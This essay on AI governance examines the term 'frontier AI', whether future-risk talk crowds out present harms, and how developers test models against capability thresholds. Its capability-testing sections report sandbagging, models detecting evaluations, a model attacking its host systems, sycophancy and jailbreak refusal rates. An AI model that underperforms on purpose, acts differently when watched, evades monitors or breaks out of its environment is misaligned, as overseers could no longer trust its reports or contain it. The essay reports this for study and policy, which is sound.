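Few people on either side dispute that AI does harm now. The argument depends on whether talk of frontier AI takes attention away from that harm, and whether dropping the word would bring it back. The same researchers could discuss the same fears under another name, and some do. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), in its survey of work on governing the most capable models, lists papers that instead use "foundation models", "generative AI", "general-purpose AI" and "artificial general intelligence". If existential risk dominates the discussion under all of these names, the word "frontier" is not the reason.

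Ravindran and colleagues keep the word "frontier" but dispute what belongs there, which they say could be the smallest model that does a job reliably. They worry about India, where computing capacity is scarce and some people assume that the country must copy the largest American and Chinese models. A ministry that wants a crop-advice service in a dozen languages may do better with a small model that it can inspect and repair. They want public AI systems to be judged by how useful they are for the resources spent, not by raw capability. On this view, the label misleads by making the most capable model sound like the one worth having, whatever its dangers. This effect is plausible, though the white paper gives no example of a spending decision that depended on the word.

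### Does fear of the future crowd out present harms?

The distraction claim can be tested if it means that when people, governments or researchers give more attention to severe future risks from AI, they give less to its present harms than they otherwise would have. A newspaper that runs ten stories about extinction and five about biased software is not evidence of distraction, because it might have run only five about biased software, or even two, without the extinction stories. A test needs a comparison group, or at least a comparison of coverage before and after attention to future risks increased.

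In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three preregistered online survey experiments in *PNAS*, with 10,800 participants in all. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various dangers. The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which respondents were already considerably more worried about.

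These experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry and fear of doom uses it up. They are weaker evidence about Helfrich's argument. They tested stories about existential risk, not the label "frontier AI", and showed people a few headlines rather than three years of news. They also measured worry, which people can increase without giving anything up. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, finds that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It discusses them alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas leave a "visibility gap" around documented social, political, economic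 and environmental harms.

An agenda has limited room, so a new issue can displace an old one even if people's worries don't change. Suppose a regulator has ten inspectors, all investigating discrimination by hiring software, and a minister asks it to study cyberattacks by advanced models as well without adding staff. Some inspectors will have to stop working on discrimination, though all ten may care about it as much as before. A survey of how much they care would therefore not detect the distraction.

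The best-known example of an agenda built around frontier AI is the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Stilgoe complained beforehand that the government had let industry set the agenda, and the programme partly supports his complaint. The government said in advance that the summit would concentrate on misuse of frontier models and loss of control over them. The first day opened with four round tables on the risks of frontier AI: misuse, unpredictable advances in capability, loss of control, and its integration into society. Only the last covered bias, disruption of elections and global inequality.

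The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union agreed at the summit is broader than that. It opens with the uses of AI in housing, employment, education, health care and justice, and lists human rights, fairness, privacy and bias among the matters that need attention, before turning to the frontier and the possibility of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Stilgoe was reportedly surprised and pleased by this breadth. But the declaration narrows again when it sets out the countries' next steps, which are to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and policies to match. The work that followed mostly left out present harms. This gives some support to the distraction claim, although no one knows whether the same governments would otherwise have met to discuss bias.

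Later events suggest that these agendas are less fixed than critics feared. The third summit in the series, held in Paris in February 2025, dropped "safety" from its title and took as its themes AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it a missed opportunity because it had given too little time to the risks of advanced AI. This was the reverse of Stilgoe's complaint, and together the two summits suggest that subjects compete for time at such meetings. The hosts decide which subjects get that time, and the Paris organisers chose differently even though their predecessors had made "frontier AI" an official term.

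The evidence on research is more favourable to the defenders of AI safety. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh systematically reviewed mainly peer-reviewed work in the field. They found a large body of concrete research on problems with current systems, such as adversarial robustness (a model's ability to cope with inputs designed to fool it) and interpretability (the study of how a model reaches its outputs). On their account, the field's work is broader than its label suggests. They also warned that equating AI safety with existential risk could put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and could make people who doubt the existential predictions resist useful safety measures.

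That finding answers the charge that safety researchers spend their time on science fiction, but it does not show how much research on discrimination or labour conditions would exist if talk of catastrophe had attracted fewer people and less money. What a review finds also depends on how its field is defined. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a common "Catastrophic Conception" of AI safety, which limits the field only or mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems, and notes that normative work questioning the field's assumptions often falls outside its remit. Even a Wikipedia article that first defines the field broadly, to include accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then says it is particularly concerned with existential risks. Some writers use "AI safety" interchangeably with "AGI safety", where AGI is artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that matches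 people across most intellectual tasks. A reviewer who searches for AI safety papers may therefore never see the work that, according to the distraction claim, has suffered.

The claim that the label "frontier AI" distracts from other harms is most plausible for money and officials' time, but the evidence there is also thinnest. Britain offers a partial example. Its Frontier AI Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, saying it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But Britain has other regulators for discrimination and data protection, and the decision would count as distraction only if their resources or their work on AI shrank as a result. The institute's staff may also never have worked on bias. Settling the question would require budgets and staff lists from before and after 2023 for both the institute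 and those regulators.

A paper aimed mainly at the critics' own habits describes a shift in private money in 2023 but does not measure it.

### Can criticism serve the industry?

In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) write from sociology, communication and information science and draw on STS. Janet Vertesi and danah boyd were also among the five researchers who described the abstraction traps in 2019. The paper examines what they call the Project of AI, the effort by wealthy funders and large companies to assemble data centres, chips, investments and political connections into a lasting position of power. They argue that several popular debates about AI act as decoys, drawing attention away from this effort whether or not the people who focus on them mean to help it.

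The paper describes five decoys, two of which bear directly on the label. The ontological decoy is the endless argument over what AI is and what it can do. Vertesi and colleagues think the question has no answer because companies benefit from keeping it open. A vague term can be applied to any product or budget. They say that in 2023 many entrepreneurs, academics and charities suddenly had to present their work as a contribution to AI, or as a criticism of it, to win grants and investment. Funders changed their priorities because they were afraid of being left behind. The paper gives no figures for this shift, which it attributes to the term "AI" rather than "frontier AI".

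The safety decoy presents safety as a matter of technical detail or distant catastrophe, which leaves out the question of who gains power. Warnings about existential risk can help the companies that issue them by suggesting that only their experts can prevent the disaster. A related regulatory decoy begins with Sam Altman of OpenAI asking the United States Senate in May 2023 for a new agency to license AI developers, after technology executives had spent two decades telling Congress that regulation was the enemy of innovation.

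Helfrich's supporters and opponents both assume that attention to future danger competes with attention to present harm. Vertesi and colleagues would say that either can distract from a third concern, the concentration of wealth and control. On their reasoning, even a campaign to abolish the phrase "frontier AI" risks becoming a distraction, since it keeps critics busy with the industry's vocabulary. They extend the point to participatory design, in which developers invite affected communities to help shape a system. They argue that such exercises can make the system look inevitable by asking people how they would like it designed but never whether they want it. Many STS scholars recommend wider participation, so this criticism also applies to others in the paper's own field.

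The argument explains why a company might welcome both excitement and alarm about its products, which the ordinary distraction claim cannot. It does not need a conspiracy, because sincere researchers can promote a decoy as well as cynical executives can. But it is hard to see what would refute it. If defining AI, making it safer, regulating it and consulting the public can all strengthen the industry, then almost any response confirms the theory, and the reader has to trust the paper's judgement about which responses are exceptions. The paper suggests targeting the networks of money and influence themselves. One could test part of the theory by asking whether companies raise money more easily after warning about their own models, or whether legislators who hear much about catastrophe go on to pass weaker competition law. Until someone does, the decoys are best treated as suspicions to check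 in each case. California's disclosure law, for example, grew out of a safety debate that Vertesi and colleagues would distrust, but it still puts new duties on large companies.

### Reasons for keeping the term

The most practical defence of "frontier AI" is that no other term conveys the same information. Schuett compares it with related terms. "General-purpose AI" stresses a model's range and "foundation model" its place in the supply chain, but only "frontier" indicates how a model compares with the best available. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many frontier-risk researchers write, makes a similar case. It calls the term very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but acknowledges the word's colonial associations and its appeal in Washington, and adds that governance should not concentrate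 on those models alone. A label with awkward connotations can still identify its subject accurately, as "Indian summer" and "Dutch courage" do.

Another reason Anderljung and colleagues tied their definition to dangerous capabilities was to keep any resulting regulation clearly connected to its purpose, public safety. They also said that if millions of people became able to build such models, it might make more sense to regulate how people use them and to strengthen defences against misuse. Their definition states the worry about danger openly, so readers can reject that worry, and to this extent the label misleads less than its critics suppose. The later definitions, which rank models only by capability, lose this advantage because the label keeps its reputation for danger while the definition no longer mentions it.

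Another reply is that attention has moved to frontier AI, but that there is nothing wrong with this. Ball recommends the governance of frontier AI as "the primary focus of short-term AI policy". Setting priorities is part of what governments do, and a priority is a distraction only if it is mistaken. The disagreement is then about how likely severe harm is, how soon it might come, and whether existing law already deals with everyday harms. Ball adds that only the developers of frontier models could take primary responsibility for some safety tasks. Discrimination by a recruitment tool is different, since the employer, the vendor and the regulator can each do something about it. If so, frontier policy and ordinary regulation need different people, and they compete less than the distraction claim assumes.

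Frontier risks and present harms may also share remedies. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take current, short-term, medium-term and long-term risks seriously. They object to the extreme optimism and extreme pessimism in the debate, including talk of superintelligence, and want governments to concentrate on holding people to account for AI systems. Some measures proposed by frontier-risk researchers fit this aim. Schuett wants developers to have an internal audit team that reports to the board of directors instead of to management and can receive complaints from whistleblowers. An employee could go to that team after finding that managers had ignored a test for cyberattack skills or evidence of racial bias.

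The second employee's chances of success depend on the scope that the company gives the auditors. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) shows how that scope can narrow. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting, and engineers use it in nuclear power and aviation. The paper says that the method could cover other risks, but its sketch of an argument for an AI model covers only catastrophic harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or serious disruption of the social and political order. A system that unfairly rejected a million job applicants might therefore pass. The paper explains that it chose this focus because companies' existing safety frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks.

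This is close to the effect Helfrich feared, though it came about without hype. Companies wrote policies about catastrophe, and researchers then adopted the scope of those policies and openly explained why. The remedy could be shared, but someone has to decide to share it. Starting from what developers already do is reasonable, and this is only one paper, so it illustrates how an agenda can pass from companies to researchers but cannot show how often that happens.

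Buhl and colleagues also cite Helfrich, in a footnote to their definition of frontier AI: "But note that the term 'frontier AI' has been criticized." Schuett's paper on internal audit, first posted in 2023 and since revised, has an almost identical sentence after its own definition. Neither paper describes the criticism or explains why the term should be kept despite it. The two notes are poor evidence of how frontier-risk researchers in general regard her argument, because they come from one small circle. Schuett is an author on both papers. The safety-case paper's five authors all worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and one of them, Markus Anderljung, was the lead author of the 2023 definition.

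Readers learn from a footnote like this that an objection exists, which is more than many papers offer, but they don't get an answer to it. A paper about auditing can reasonably leave a dispute about words aside. Schuett partly justifies his choice by listing the term's users: the British government, two international summits, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum. A writer who wants to reach those readers will use their word. But the list also shows how a disputed category becomes established, because each new user makes the next one's choice easier to explain. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, the World Internet Conference report, kept the word while stretching it to cover robots and groups of cooperating agents.

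An adequate reply would have to address the premise Helfrich's argument depends on. It could cite the survey experiments, which are evidence that frightening stories do not make people care less about present harm. It would also have to explain why researchers who say their methods could apply to many kinds of risk so often take their list of risks from the companies they study.

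## How do developers assess risk from a model's capabilities?

The lists of risks that researchers borrow from AI companies come from the companies' frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which a developer explains what it will test for and how it will respond. Most frameworks describe a similar procedure. The developer chooses a few kinds of severe harm, works out how someone could use a model to cause each one, and designs tests on that basis. The developer then tries to get the model's best performance on the tests and compares the result with a threshold set beforehand. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and then decides whether to release it. Each step requires someone to make a judgement that test results cannot settle.

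In 2026, for example, OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. The same year, Anthropic concluded that several of its Claude models could help people make known chemical or biological weapons but had not reached the company's threshold for new ones. Each company judged its own models against its own thresholds and wrote the public account.

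### Which harms get a threshold

After the Bletchley summit, governments commissioned a regular scientific review of AI risk. Its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), compares the frameworks of twelve developers. Most of these frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act with a high degree of autonomy. A few also cover other risks, as this selection shows.

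| Developer | Harms its framework covered in the February 2026 comparison |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Anthropic | CBRN weapons; autonomous AI research; cyberattacks (under assessment) |
| Google | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
| NVIDIA | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons; manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale |
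| Cohere | Malicious use, including child sexual exploitation; harm in ordinary use, such as illegal discrimination |

Bengio and colleagues note that unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery, such as fake nude pictures of real people, receive less emphasis. Neither harm is rare or speculative. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities from a conference in May, cites an estimate that realistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse increased by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. It also cites a Unicef finding that 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year.

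A company may address a harm that its framework omits. Most closed models from reputable developers refuse to make fake nudes, according to the Singapore group, and OpenAI tests how its models respond to users under 18 on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. But a bad score on those tests does not trigger the framework's promise to halt development. A reasonable argument for leaving fake nudes out of the framework is that openly available models have already spread the ability to make them, so a threshold would not single out a frontier model. The Singapore group also thinks the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt safeguards that already exist. This argument does not work for surveillance, where a more capable model might well make a difference.

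The choice of domains therefore depends on how someone weighs many separate harms against a small chance of one disaster. A test can measure how often a model produces a fake nude, but it can't measure whether a million of them are worse than a slight rise in the risk of an epidemic. The international report's scope has narrowed in the same direction. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities" and aims to complement work on the rest by other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel.

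### From a threat model to a test

Once a developer has chosen a domain, it writes a threat model describing who might cause harm, what they lack, and how the AI model could supply it. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on its policy, a model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known kinds of weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and people with far more expertise. The same model can reach one threshold but not the other because the threat models involve different attackers.

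Developers can then test for the missing ingredient by setting the model questions, having experts search for dangerous uses (red-teaming), or running an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and without it. The Singapore group reports that leading models have surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. This is alarming under a threat model in which would-be attackers mainly lack written know-how, but it matters much less if they lack hands-on skill or the right materials. The score alone can't establish which they lack.

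Tests for cyberattacks are closer to the harm they stand for, because breaking into a copy of a program is nearly the same as breaking into the program itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI did not rely on that result, because published flaws and their solutions may appear in a model's training data. It built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

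### Getting the model to do its best

A model that does badly on a test may be unable to do the task, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. Testers therefore try to draw out the model's best performance by giving it tools, making small changes to its internal workings, or using a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Even then, the worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on what the model could do. The Singapore group gives an example from April 2025, when OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how readily GPT-4o flattered its users, to the point of affirming self-harm. The group concludes more generally that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

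Some recent models also behave differently when their instructions look like a test. Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, decided that its evaluations of Claude 4.6 could not reliably show how well the model's behaviour matched its developer's intentions, because the model so often wrote that it was probably being evaluated. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when testers' instructions pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. Testers have to decide when they have looked hard enough, and that is harder when a model can hide its abilities.

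A model that fails a hundred attacks in a capability test may still be able to carry one out, whereas a single success proves that it can. Anthropic's negative finding on CB-2 therefore needs more support than OpenAI's positive finding on Astra.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity and build working attacks on them in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September it said that Astra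 met the threshold.

The evidence for the second statement included assessments by experts. Once a well-defended browser opened a single file, Astra could break out of the browser's protective "sandbox" and run commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. These are strong results, but the threshold requires "many" systems, and OpenAI's announcement describes one browser and one operating system. The announcement also says Astra worked without "a person guiding each step", which is looser than the threshold's "without human intervention". OpenAI had to decide that this was close enough. Few people are likely to object, since any error was on the side of caution, but a company could use the same latitude to decide the other way.

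### Claude and the CB-2 threshold

Anthropic's 2026 documents contain the less secure, negative kind of finding. In June Anthropic treated Mythos 5, then its most capable model, as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not cross CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could give significant uplift to well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same rating, having considered it no more capable overall than Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards. Giving a weaker model the same rating as a stronger one is reasonable if the stronger model's rating was right. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the company later released Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5, again treating it as a CB-1 model.

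Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2 shortly before the June decision. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' policy documents, records that the threshold used to describe help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new version requires that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. Perhaps the company always meant that, but significant help to well-resourced attackers sounds closer to the old description. A reader who sees only the rating, "CB-1 but not CB-2", would not know that it might have been different under the old wording.

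Anthropic has also begun to rely less on yes-or-no thresholds in general. Version 3.0 of its policy, adopted in February 2026, puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2* of the same third-party notes that define CB-1. Judgement matters more now partly because models score near the maximum on many of the concrete tests. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's later finding that Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2, and stressed how much that finding depended on labour-intensive evaluations by people. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of dated from May, two models earlier in Anthropic's most capable line. Expert trials are probably the better evidence, but they are slow, and Anthropic now releases a major model every month or two.

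### Safeguards and the decision to release

Frameworks set out what the literature calls if-then commitments, in which a developer commits to a certain precaution if a model reaches a certain capability threshold. The precautions range from closer monitoring to withholding the model. For Critical models, OpenAI's framework requires a halt to further development until safeguards and security reach a matching standard, and it requires safeguards even when only staff use the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the evidence about Astra and the attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra had no part, as reasons to strengthen the company's protections at every stage of training.

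Developers then test whether the safeguards work. In OpenAI's tests of cyber "jailbreaks", prompts that try to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI hopes to catch the rest with automatic filters and account monitoring. The company also built tests, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, that are designed to get a model to break into the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra in none.

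OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released Astra on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI warned that the checks might also stop legitimate work, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). No test shows how many blocked defenders are worth one blocked attacker, or how low a failure rate is "sufficient". The *International AI Safety Report* finds no established mechanism for validating such decisions before release.

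A safety case is one way to make these judgements explicit. Buhl and colleagues want it to include a structured argument, the supporting evidence, the objective the system has to meet and the scope within which the argument holds. The developer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe and has to persuade a reviewer otherwise. A framework sets rules for all of a company's models, while a safety case covers one model in one setting and requires the developer to justify the rules as well. Anthropic would have to show that a model is below CB-2 and also explain why that makes it safe enough to release.

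The simplest kind of safety case argues that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, which Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument. Developers of weaker models could rely on it, but OpenAI no longer can in cybersecurity. Its public reasoning about Astra now relies on two harder arguments, that the safeguards will hold and that the model will not misuse its abilities. Buhl and colleagues foresee both arguments being used for more dangerous systems, but concede that nobody yet knows how to make them reliably. In other industries, critics have complained that safety cases create false confidence, and there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners think they do.

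### Ability instead of probability

Engineers usually describe risk as the chance of a harm combined with how bad it would be. Aviation and nuclear power set numerical limits on that basis. Frontier safety frameworks typically set thresholds for what a model can do instead of numerical limits on risk. Cohere is a partial exception, since it rates the likelihood and severity of harm in context, on a scale from low to very high.

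Buhl and colleagues give an example of a numerical limit, under which a risk is unacceptable if the system has a one in ten million (10⁻⁷) or greater chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. To apply this limit to misuse, a developer would need at least three numbers: how many people a year seriously attempt such an attack with the model's help (*N*), what fraction of them get past the safeguards (*s*), and how much the model raises each one's chance of success (*u*). The added annual risk is roughly *N* × *s* × *u* when that product is small.

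Suppose, with invented figures, that safeguards stop 99% of attempts and that the model raises an attacker's chance of success by one in ten thousand. With 100 serious attempts a year, the added risk is 100 × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the limit. With one attempt every ten years, the same model adds a risk of 10⁻⁷, which equals the limit. An uplift study might help to estimate the increase in an attacker's chance of success (*u*), and red-teaming might help to estimate how well the safeguards work (*s*). But the number of attempts (*N*) depends on how many people try to commit mass murder and how often, which no test of the model can reveal.

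This explains why developers prefer capability thresholds. The Singapore group says thresholds usually rest on measurable indicators, such as evaluation results, that serve as early warnings or red lines. A guessed probability could also be worse than none, because it would give the false impression of rigour that Jasanoff criticised in older forms of risk assessment.

But a capability threshold gives the same rating to a model that fifty vetted testers can use and one that anybody can download, even though *N* and *s* differ greatly between them. It also hides how much risk the company is willing to accept. Under the numerical rule, anyone could ask why the limit is 1,000 deaths and not 100. "Could significantly help" a person with a science degree implies a limit but does not state one. Several companies partly avoid the question by judging marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what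 existing technology already poses. By that standard, each model in a series could pass because it adds only a little risk, even if together they added a great deal.

### Why defenders start with capabilities

Frontier-risk researchers know that ability is not the same as harm, but they start with ability partly because a developer can measure it before anyone outside the company has used the model. Evidence about effects on society arrives later and is hard to interpret because the consequences are, as the Singapore group puts it, "diffuse and systemic". The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the evidence dilemma: governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. Capability tests provide some evidence in time to act on it. They can also reveal abilities that criminals haven't yet thought of using, which wouldn't appear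 in records of past incidents.

The possibility of irreversible harm strengthens the case. A company can correct a chatbot that gives bad financial advice, and its customers can sue, but nobody can recall a released pathogen. Developers cannot take back published model weights either, and users can remove a model's safeguards fairly easily. The Singapore group estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so when a test finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, defenders may have less than a year before anyone can download a model that has it. The argument is weaker when misuse of an ability does limited damage and the company can switch the ability off on its own servers.

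General-purpose models also have too many uses to list. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and a small number of models underlie products in health care, finance and education, often from firms that the original developer does not supervise. A developer cannot study all of those settings before release, whereas a model that can write a working cyberattack has that ability in every one of them. Bengio and colleagues conclude in the international report that this variety also makes it very difficult to design tests that anticipate every way a model could fail.

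Both groups discuss field tests, and neither proposes that developers test only capabilities. The Singapore group says that research greatly under-emphasises the effects of AI on society. How far capability tests can establish risk without field tests and research on social effects is also disputed. The argument from countless uses applies only to models that have them. A firm that sells a system for screening job applicants, for example, knows who will use it and on whom, and can test it in that setting.

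## Can a model's risk be judged apart from its use?

Defenders of capability tests start with the model because a general-purpose model has too many uses for its developer to examine. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) draw the opposite conclusion from this variety of uses. They argue that, with a few exceptions, a question about a model's safety is meaningful only if it specifies the setting in which someone will use the model. If they are right, a developer's laboratory tests can show what a model does but not how dangerous it is.

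### What the model cannot know

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing messages tailored to one person from public information. Such a message might mention an urgent deadline on the reader's current project and ask them to open a file. Every sentence could come from a real colleague. The harm lies in the file, which the model has no access to, so a developer could not prevent its model from writing phishing emails without stopping it from writing emails at all.

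This problem differs from jailbreaking, which exploits a weakness that the developer can try to repair. A criminal who asks for a polite reminder about a deadline has broken no rule. More training would not help the model refuse, because nothing in the request shows that it is criminal. A developer that relies on refusals will therefore help some criminals and turn away honest users.

The essay extends the argument to disinformation and biological weapons. It cites research that found true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could therefore ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context by hand. Would-be bioterrorists can already find information about pathogens on the internet, and have more trouble obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the pathogen.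 A model might help with those steps, but most of the questions involved would be ordinary biology questions, so a model that could never assist an attacker would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering.

The phishing example is the strongest of these, because nothing in a good phishing email distinguishes it from an honest one. In biology, the word "most" allows for a few questions that hardly any honest user would ask. A model could refuse those without hindering many honest users. How much protection that gave would depend on whether attackers needed the answers.

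Narayanan and Kapoor limited their claim mainly to misuse, including minor kinds such as cheating on homework. They thought it applied less strongly to bias and accidents, and gave no full analysis of failures in which the model itself misbehaves, as in the later attack on Hugging Face. They agreed that it makes sense to study the model where people rely on its bad legal or medical advice. They also accepted that some output, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text, is harmful whatever anyone does with it.

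Narayanan and Kapoor's original list of exceptions also included fake nude images. They corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person in the picture has consented, so these images are another instance of the rule. But they still thought it was worthwhile for a model to refuse to make any nudes, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. A model that lacks the context to judge a request may therefore still be a sensible place to intervene, if refusing everyone does little harm.

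### Four recommendations

The essay recommends placing most defences against misuse where attackers use a model's output, which for phishing means email scanners and lists of known harmful addresses. It also recommends that assessors measure marginal risk, or what a model adds to existing dangers. Red teams, it argues, should stop asking whether a model can be misused, since every model can be, and instead find out what the newest models enable attackers to do, so that defenders have early warning.

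Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted outsiders to lead this testing, because of the developers' incentives. A developer that catches its model producing dangerous text can correct it and avoid bad publicity, but one that builds the best automated hacking system it can on top of its model may discover a danger it can't remove, and would then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway. Outsiders have interests too: until shortly before the essay appeared, much of the evidence on AI and biological weapons had come from groups funded by a few effective altruism organisations, which the essay gives as a reason for caution.

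These recommendations keep capability tests, since early warning depends on them, but change who acts on the results. Under a frontier safety framework, a bad result mainly requires the developer to add safeguards to its own model. Narayanan and Kapoor would also send it to the email provider, bank or social media company that has to cope with the attack.

### Safety as a model property, sometimes

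Cullen O'Keefe, who had helped to write the 2023 definition of frontier AI, replied within two months in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He thought the essay made several important points and some incorrect ones. He argued that developers should sometimes act on the model, and at other times on the system around it or the deployment context. Deciding between them takes skill, he wrote, and blanket statements that exclude one or the other are unhelpful.

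Narayanan and Kapoor use "model property" differently from O'Keefe. They mean that what makes something dangerous usually lies outside the model, while he means that working on the model is sometimes worthwhile. Both can be true. A car's safety depends on the driver, the road and the weather, but manufacturers still fit better brakes. The charge of making blanket statements fits the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay better than its text, which lists exceptions and denies that work on models is useless. The two sides still disagree about how many exceptions to allow.

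A model that knows no more chemistry than a school textbook cannot give anyone substantial help with a nerve agent, whoever uses it and wherever. Low ability can therefore settle a safety question about the model alone, which is the idea behind inability arguments in safety cases. High ability doesn't settle the question, because it shows that harm is possible but not that it is likely. Inability arguments also have limits, since testers struggle to prove that a model is unable to do something, and such arguments cannot rule out phishing with any model that can write a good email.

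The claim that a model lacks context also depends on nobody giving it any. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) starts from the same difficulty, that a request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it. Safety systems often try to infer the context from the request itself, which lets an attacker invent a cover story. The paper proposes checking the user, through an institutional affiliation or the kind of identity check that banks use. A virologist at a recognised laboratory could then get an answer that the same model would refuse to give a stranger. OpenAI's decision to limit Astra's advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers follows a similar logic.

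Such checks work best where few people have a good reason to ask. They would do little about phishing, since almost everyone has a good reason to send email, and nobody can impose them on a model that people download and run themselves. The checks are part of the service around the model and supply information that the model itself lacked, so the proposal weakens the 2024 essay's pessimism more than its central claim.

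*Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, reaches a conclusion close to O'Keefe's by a different argument. It distinguishes control over the training data, changes to the model's internal workings, and guardrails on the inputs, outputs and actions of a deployed system. Each can fail in characteristic ways when developers use it alone, so the paper recommends combining them. This is a reason to keep model-level safeguards even if none of them is dependable, but it doesn't show how much to spend on them.

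### Marginal risk, with an example

Narayanan and Kapoor had worked with a larger group on a method for assessing marginal risk, which also takes account of existing defences. Using it, the group found that openly available models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws but substantial risk in the making of non-consensual intimate images.

Suppose that a fraud succeeds only if a message passes the email filter, the reader responds, and the bank fails to notice the suspicious payment. The chance of success is the product of the three probabilities. A new model writes messages that are twice as likely to get a response, and the email company later halves the chance that a message passes its filter.

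| Situation (all figures invented) | Passes the filter | Reader responds | Bank misses it | Fraud succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.006 |
| With the model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.012 |
| With the model and a stricter filter | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.006 |

The model raises the number of successful frauds from 6 to 12 per thousand messages, so its marginal risk is 6 frauds per thousand. The stricter filter removes that increase without any change to the model. A laboratory test that measured only how persuasive the messages were would give the same result with either filter.

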